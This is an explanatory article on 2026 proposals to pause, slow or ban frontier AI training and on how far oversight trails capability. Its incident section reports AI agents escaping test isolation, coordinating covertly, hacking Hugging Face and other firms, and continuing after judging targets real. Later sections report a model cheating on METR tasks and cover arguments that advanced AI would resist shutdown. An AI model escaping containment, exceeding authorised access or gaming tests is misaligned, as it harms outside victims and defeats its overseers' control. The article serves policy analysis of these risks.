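# Pausing or slowing the training of the most powerful AI systems so that oversight can keep pace

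## What a pause, a slowdown and a ban would each stop

Proposals to pause or slow artificial intelligence concern only frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. Supporters want those companies to stop or slow their work until oversight catches up. Oversight here means the rules for AI development and the bodies inside and outside the companies that can inspect, test and stop the work.

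In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on advanced AI research. The letter did not change the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The same article covered the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Debate about a pause resumed in July 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. On 28 July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government for tools to control the pace of automated AI research, AFP reported in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). A bill to pause advanced AI reached Congress on 3 September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to ask the whole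 industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused US organisations of "fearmongering", White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

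### How a frontier model is made, and where a limit can bite

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large dataset through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the model picks up its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei said it can last months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips.

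The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. The scores can come from human reviewers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The company then tests the model, and outside groups often do too. After that, the company can use the model internally for its own coding and research, which may include research on the next model. The last stage is release to customers. These stages can overlap, since developers also test models during training.

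A limit can bite at any of these points, and by the end of 2026 there was at least one example for each:

- **Pretraining.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.
- **Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs after the July breach, as it said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
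- **Testing.** Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that its own models might have reached the internet during tests. It described the episode in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- **Internal use.** Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, and Reuters adds that it has pushed back the full internal deployment of one model.
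- **Release.** Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds. Both companies complied until the government reversed the orders, AFP reported.

A halt to pretraining leaves existing models in use, and developers can keep strengthening them through reinforcement learning unless the rule covers that too. A halt to release keeps a new model from the public but doesn't limit what the model does inside the company. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators could block either step, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

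A halt could also start earlier than any of these stages, at the chip factory. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers want to stop production of chips that can train frontier models, while factories go on making chips that can only run approved ones. People could then keep using AI for years after the training of new frontier models had stopped.

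### Four kinds of limit

Any of these proposals can be described by what it limits, whom it binds, what starts it, what ends it and who enforces it. Four common types differ on these five points.

A pause stops a defined class of AI development for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A graduated slowdown lets development continue at a limited rate, with checks or waiting periods between steps. Its advocates in 2026 call this "pacing". A conditional pause is a promise to stop if a model crosses a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards, and it changes nothing before then. A ban prohibits development with no scheduled end, usually of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains.

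MeriTalk reports that the 3 September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar contains both a pause and a ban. It also reports that major AI companies have said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, which is the simplest form of conditional pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait, whose terms are described in Business Standard, is the clearest working example of a graduated slowdown.

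| Type | Example | What it limits | Whom it binds | What starts it | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development | Companies and individuals under US law | Enactment | A working federal agency with safety rules and a review process | US government, by dissolving companies and jailing offenders |
| Graduated slowdown | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | End of training for each model that advances the frontier | Day 14 | Anthropic |
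| Conditional pause | AI companies' statements | The company's own development | The company that made the promise | Technology that outruns its safeguards | Safeguards catching up, by implication | The same company |
| Ban | Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI | Companies and individuals under US law | Enactment | Nothing scheduled | The new agency |

Proposals do not always fit a single category. The October 2025 statement asks for a conditional ban, prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as The Decoder reported. Someone who doubts that scientists will ever reach that consensus could still reasonably call it a ban.

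It is tempting to think of a graduated slowdown as a mild pause. But the two differ in kind, and the easiest way to see it is to ask what happens if nobody decides anything. Under a pause that waits on a condition, work stays stopped, so the burden falls on whoever wants to resume. Under a slowdown, work carries on. A 14-day wait runs out on day 14 whether or not the people checking the model have finished, and the burden falls on whoever wants more time. (A pause of fixed length, like the six months proposed in 2023, also runs out on its date, but training does stop in the meantime.)

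If a pause covers every route to a stronger model and developers obey it, models stop improving, and even slow progress on testing and regulation helps oversight catch up. During a slowdown, models keep improving, so oversight catches up only if it improves faster than the models are allowed to. Requiring a wait before each new model can help develop its successor delays each generation by at most the length of that wait, so it can slow development but not stop it.

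The people making the proposals insist that a slowdown is different from a pause. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A day later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that works on AI forecasting and policy, published a reply by Lifland. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He therefore disagrees with Amodei partly about whether to pause before slowing down.

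The press is less careful and often calls both a "pause". UA.News put "a six-week pause" in its headline about Anthropic's delay, although the article notes that smaller-scale research at the company continues. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* discussed Amodei's September plan under the heading "The Politics of a Pause". The employees' July petition asked for the ability to brake, without calling for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, but AFP summarised it as a call to slow down the release of advanced models.

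Anthropic's delay is a borderline case. On the five settings, it looks like a small pause meant to support a slowdown. It halts one stage of work at one company, and Amodei says he will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January.

### The incidents of 2026

Earlier arguments about catastrophic risk from AI were mostly about systems that did not exist yet. In 2026 there were actual cases. The largest involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets.

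In July, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test on several models. It had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. The models worked as agents, using software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, began sharing discoveries on an improvised message board, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to the test.

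According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

The agents' reasons were mundane, as far as OpenAI could reconstruct them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the right answer through cheating but believed the grading software would also check how they had found it, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this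 against the goal of finding a solution.

OpenAI was slow to recognize the problem. An internal team saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first unintended internet access and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

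OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software online, which then ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

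Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the field's word for whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when the models had good reason to think that everything was staged, but less convincing for what came next. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real, then convinced itself again that it was simulated. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. The company later reported a fourth incident.

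Google confirmed in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May during another test run by Irregular. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details found in public records in the other two. Google said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped before doing further damage, and that it saw no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta also acknowledged that a model had hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access, but denied that the model had escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

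The OpenAI incidents are more alarming than those involving Claude and Gemini, which used access that someone had left open. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and cooperated across tasks that were meant to be separate. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* connects the contractor Irregular with incidents at all four companies, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so one contractor's mistakes cannot explain all the incidents.

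Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is an executive's extrapolation from one event and deserves caution. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

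The incidents are only indirect evidence for a pause, though. All of them happened during testing, so a freeze on releases would not have prevented them. A freeze on new pretraining ordered on 1 July would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model behind it already existed. Rules about how companies test and contain their models might have. Using the incidents to argue for slowing development as a whole also depends on the premise that models are improving faster than companies and governments can build the safeguards.

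## Why oversight should keep pace with capability, and how far it trails

The premise that models are improving faster than anyone can build safeguards is the first step in a longer argument. Most supporters of a pause or a slowdown accept some version of it:

1. AI capability can grow faster than the institutions that oversee it can learn and act.
2. Some of the harms that more capable systems might cause would be permanent.
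3. Rules that governments write after a permanent harm come too late to prevent it.
4. So developers should not push capability beyond what overseers can examine and stop.

The first three statements don't establish the fourth on their own. It also requires judging that the harm from waiting is smaller than the risk it removes, and a person who expects AI to cure diseases soon will judge that harm to be large. The statements also don't show whether developers should slow down or overseers should speed up. Either would close the gap, so the case for slowing depends on how much faster oversight can get.

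Premise 2 covers a fairly small class of harms. It mostly excludes the 2026 intrusions, since the victims could replace stolen credentials and repair the flaws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave two candidates for this class: biological weapons that threaten millions of people, and autonomous misbehaviour that in extreme cases threatens humanity. The theft of a model's weights is a less dramatic candidate, since nobody can recall the copies.

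Premise 3 is true almost by definition, but it matters less if smaller accidents come before larger ones. Aviation regulators learned from crashes that were irreversible for the people on board but limited in scale. If AI accidents also start small, rules that come too late for one accident can still be in time for a worse one. The Hugging Face breach fits that pattern. But the argument requires only a serious chance that the pattern fails, either because the first biological or loss-of-control disaster has no smaller one before it, or because people don't understand the smaller one in time, as when OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its own agents were doing.

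### Collingridge, the pacing problem and Amodei's essay

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the scholar David Collingridge argued that society can still steer a technology early in its life, but that "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" at that stage to justify doing so. By the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects show up only as people turn it into products, deploy it widely and come to depend on it.

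Collingridge wanted society to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, keep alternatives open and move in small steps, rather than wait for better forecasts. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". From cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, he drew up warning signs that this cost would be high: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI development has at least the last three. But a model is easier to correct than a nuclear plant in one respect, because a company can switch it off the same day, provided nobody has copied the weights.

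Genus and Stirling explain that he also saw competition as an obstacle to control, because rivals concentrate on improving one favoured path and stop looking at others. His work therefore offers only partial support for a simple pause. If people discover a technology's harms mainly by using it, overseers will know no more after a halt than before unless they do something with the time. His advice is closer to a graduated slowdown, with steps small enough to reverse.

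Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem". New technologies develop ever faster while legislatures gridlock, regulations become hard to change and courts take years, so some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Overseers facing a pacing problem may know what to do but be unable to do it in time, and faster procedures would help them a good deal. Collingridge's overseers, by contrast, don't know what to do, and a larger staff won't necessarily help them.

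Amodei applied both ideas to AI. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He welcomed governments' first steps but worried that they were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

He also said Anthropic hadn't asked for binding rules sooner because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could easily direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that mattered very little, while missing some of the largest risks. So it supported laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing, with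 government power to block a release.

Amodei runs a company that these rules would govern, and strict rules can also burden its smaller rivals, so his support for regulation isn't disinterested. But his admission about Anthropic's policy is more credible because it reflects badly on his own company. The June essay asked for faster oversight, and he didn't ask the industry to slow down until September.

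### How fast capability is growing

Premise 1 is the one supported by measurements. A widely quoted measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives AI agents the same tasks, then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means roughly even odds of success on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model can work alone for two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person does.

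Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but estimates of the doubling time vary. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the trend again:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimated growth is faster when the trend starts at a later date, and also when it is measured on the new tasks. Part of the increase on the new tasks comes from the change in measurement. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while the estimate for GPT-5, a much later model, rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks its tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones.

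Small corrections can also change the estimated doubling time. In March METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the January figures, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and its Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. Those two points imply a doubling about every 113 days. If Opus 4.5 took the full 20% cut and the older model none, the doubling time would be about 130 days. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. One of the researchers who built the measure, writing for METR (2026), passed on a colleague's warning that errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

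By the middle of 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. Stanford HAI (2026), which surveys the field each year, reports more broadly that models reach top scores within months on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years.

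The evidence for rapid growth in capability is good up to early 2026, but after that the measurements are no longer reliable. Their failure also supports premise 1, because the people trying to measure capability had fallen behind it.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI also shortens the work of building the next model, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. This is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Anthropic put the share below 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In its June report, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic noted that AI systems took fifteen months to go from reproducing about 20% of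 the results in a benchmark of published papers to reaching the benchmark's ceiling.

These figures describe how much work AI does, which can rise a lot without speeding up progress much. If half the work of building a model stays at human speed, the whole job goes only twice as fast even if AI does the other half instantly. This is Amdahl's law, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into it because Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. That review is also a safety check, so a company in a hurry has a reason to weaken oversight by reviewing less.

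METR tried to measure the overall pace from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate rests mainly on a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

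According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and it saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.8 times its old pace, with humans still in charge of the research.

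The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company unless they exaggerated or something else held the work back.

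Anthropic had been more cautious. Its public report in August said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than double, and in September it still had not found a sustained doubling. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that a private version of the August report was less firm, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 "plausible". The company and its assessors were therefore closer than the headlines suggest, since both put the figure near 2 with a wide margin on either side.

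Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but defended them. His reason is fair, since a public account of what drives the acceleration could spread it, but it would not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy.

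An overseer who waits for models to be released could also miss an acceleration while it is happening. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see one jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. METR's estimate depends partly on internal models that nobody outside could test.

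### Twenty-four months of the EU AI Act

Premise 1 doesn't depend on any of these speed-ups. Even by the slow estimates, growth is faster than lawmaking. The European Union's AI Act is a convenient test of this because its dates are fixed.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties on companies that make general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026, 24 months after the Act entered into force. A measure that doubles every 4 months, close to METR's estimate since 2023, doubles six times in that period, growing 64-fold. At a doubling every 7 months, METR's original headline figure, it grows about 11-fold. If the 89-day doubling trend had held throughout, it would have grown about 300-fold.

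The wide spread between 11-fold and 300-fold growth hardly matters for premise 1. Even if models handle tasks only eleven times as long when a regulator's powers begin as they did when the law took effect, the regulator already has a different job from the one the law's drafters had in mind. The spread matters much more for the remedy, because an agency that could keep up with 11-fold growth might fall far behind 300-fold growth.

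None of these multiples, including the 64-fold rise in time horizon, measures how much more dangerous models have become or how outdated the law is. METR's tasks are clean, self-contained and mostly about software. METR found that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, and at the start of 2026 one leading model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Success half the time is also a low standard for work where mistakes have serious consequences, though it may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying. The same number can therefore overstate danger in one setting and understate it in another. Danger also depends on what access people give a model, what it tries to do with that access and how well others have defended themselves.

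Companies had legal duties during the second year of the EU's 24-month gap between passing the AI Act and enforcing it, and such a gap gives them time to prepare. But in July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Who can see, test or stop a training run

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes governance and evaluation methods as struggling to match the pace of AI. How far oversight trails depends on what each body responsible for it can do. Those who argue that oversight should keep pace want overseers to be able to examine and stop development, so a useful test is whether each body can see a training run, test the resulting model, or halt the run.

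| Body or agreement | See the run? | Test the model? | Stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Only through what states and companies tell it | No | In theory, by binding resolution |
| National AI security institutes | Only what companies share | Yes, usually by agreement | No |
| European Commission | Partly | Yes, for models on the EU market | No, but it can restrict sales |
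| White House Accord | Perhaps, through auditors | Perhaps, through auditors | No |

The UN General Assembly created the first two bodies in August 2025. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review existing research and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss that report and their own approaches at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, it conducts no inspections. Both UN bodies could still help with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by spreading knowledge to countries without frontier developers.

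The Security Council, by contrast, can issue decisions that bind every member state. The United States and China can each veto these decisions, so the Council could restrain frontier developers only if both governments allowed it. The Council heard from Altman and Amodei about the risks of AI in September 2026, but that briefing was not binding.

National institutes do much of the technical work of oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute built the software framework that METR now uses to run its tests, and it also tests companies' models before release. But it relies on the companies' cooperation and has no legal power to halt training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in a similar position. When the US government held back new models earlier in 2026, it used national security powers that belong to other parts of government, and it applied them to releases rather than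 training.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers in the table. A company must notify it within two weeks of knowing that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Commission can demand documents, order access to a model for evaluation by its experts, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. But the AI Act mostly does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches that market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity in the July breach, so the Act would probably have given the Commission little power over it.

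President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor with real access could learn a lot, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can carry on even if it dislikes the auditor's conclusion.

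None of these bodies can reliably stop a training run inside a company in California. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in. National governments could stop one, since they control the territory where the data centres are, but finding a hidden run abroad is a separate technical problem.

### Speeding up oversight and leaving capability alone

The main alternative to slowing AI is to speed up oversight. A standing agency could act without a new statute for each problem. Officials could update technical rules themselves, as the European Commission already can with the EU's compute threshold. Governments could also pay for more testers and give them a legal right to access AI systems. People who regard AI as a normal technology tend to prefer this to a pause, because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

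Amodei's June proposal is one detailed version, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism. Companies would have to secure their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

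Faster oversight is enough where what's missing is money, staff or access. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure a model's time horizon. In theory these take a day, but broken infrastructure and manual checks for cheating usually stretch the process to a week or two. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited. More engineers would help with both problems and would cost very little compared with a frontier training run. On access, METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A statute could remove that right without slowing anyone's research.

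Extra funding isn't enough where nobody yet knows how to run the test. To measure how long a month-long task takes a human, someone has to spend a month on it, and funding can pay for more people but can't shorten that time. Tests for bad intentions are in a worse state. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to spot, which it found somewhat reassuring, but said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to hide them. METR considered this impossible to check with ordinary testing before release.

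Even good testers struggle to keep up. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company finished training at least one new model and probably two. A capability that doubles every four months grows by more than half in that time. Being a few months out of date may be tolerable if the assessment informs a decision the company can reverse, such as a release to customers, but probably not if it is supposed to catch a model that could escape control or help someone build a biological weapon.

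The stage at which oversight applies also matters. Amodei's June plan would have let governments block deployment, but the 2026 incidents happened during testing. By November, his proposed legislation also covered training and internal use, which a faster regulator would need to oversee.

Once a regulator can withhold approval, the choice between faster oversight and slower development becomes less clear-cut. If a company must pass a test and the agency has no valid test ready, the agency can either approve the model without adequate oversight or hold it back, which turns a policy of faster oversight into a slowdown. Amodei worries that a flood of AI-designed drugs could create a similar backlog in medicine, where approval typically takes seven to eight years. An AI regulator could also face a backlog, and legislators would have to decide in advance whether models must wait for approval.

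## The case for stopping now

Some people would halt the training of all new frontier models now instead of deciding which ones to approve. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, that developers can't tell in advance which model will be dangerous, and that a halt is easier to define and enforce than a limit on the pace of development.

The fullest version of the first argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years. It runs roughly like this:

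1. Developers grow a model rather than design it. They choose the data and the scoring, and training then sets billions of weights that nobody can read as a list of goals.
2. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people invented contraception.
3. A system far more capable than people, with aims even slightly different from theirs, would have uses for the resources they live on and a reason to stop them from switching it off.
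4. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to win that conflict. The first system strong enough to win is also the first real test, and nobody survives a failure to learn from it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Engineers in other fields also start out ignorant, but they can fail and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left. Probes sometimes fail even though their builders understand the physics very well, and AI developers don't understand their systems that well.

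Critics doubt that the line between weak and strong systems is so sharp. If capability rises gradually, methods that work on one model may need only small changes for the next. Models have also become much better at understanding what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. The July breach gives them some support, because one of OpenAI's agents suspected that its attack was unauthorised and carried on. But the agents were pursuing a test result, which is roughly what their training had rewarded, and the newest Claude model did stop when it concluded that its target was real. The incidents are good evidence that developers can't yet control their models reliably, but much weaker evidence that a superhuman model would kill everyone. Still, someone who put the chance at one in ten might want to stop, so the case for stopping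 doesn't require the certainty expressed in the book's title.

Yudkowsky made the second argument in a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He wrote that nobody can calculate which capability will arrive when, so a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. OpenAI's eight weeks of confusion about its own agents make this easier to believe than it was in 2023. If developers can't tell where the line is, the cautious course is to stop where they are. But this reasoning would have applied equally in 2019, when OpenAI held back its small GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Advocates need a further reason to think the line is near now, and they point to the 2026 incidents and the growing share of AI research done by AI.

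The third argument is that a halt is easier to enforce than a slowdown. To limit the pace of AI progress, officials need an agreed way to measure it, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method. Under a halt, any large training run is a violation, so inspectors don't need to measure how fast a developer is progressing.

A halt based on a fixed cap on computing power is simple to enforce only while the cap stays at the right level. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed cap would permit models that once needed eight times as much computation. A halt would slow the research behind such gains but probably not end it. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and wanted the cap lowered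 over time, which would require someone to keep measuring progress. A halt is still easier to enforce than a slowdown, but the need for this measurement reduces its advantage.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

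"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 would have stayed in use, and companies could have kept training smaller models and building products. The letter described this as a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models, and stated that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

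A rule against training systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 would have been difficult to follow, because developers find out how powerful a model is by training it and would have had to forecast the result. Training compute is the natural substitute, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so a rival who wanted to comply would not have known what the limit was.

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, introduce watermarks for AI-generated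 material, auditing and liability for harm, and provide public funding for safety research. Nobody could have finished all of this in six months, since the EU's AI Act alone took more than three years.

If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say which governments should act, under what law, or how they should treat a company that refused.

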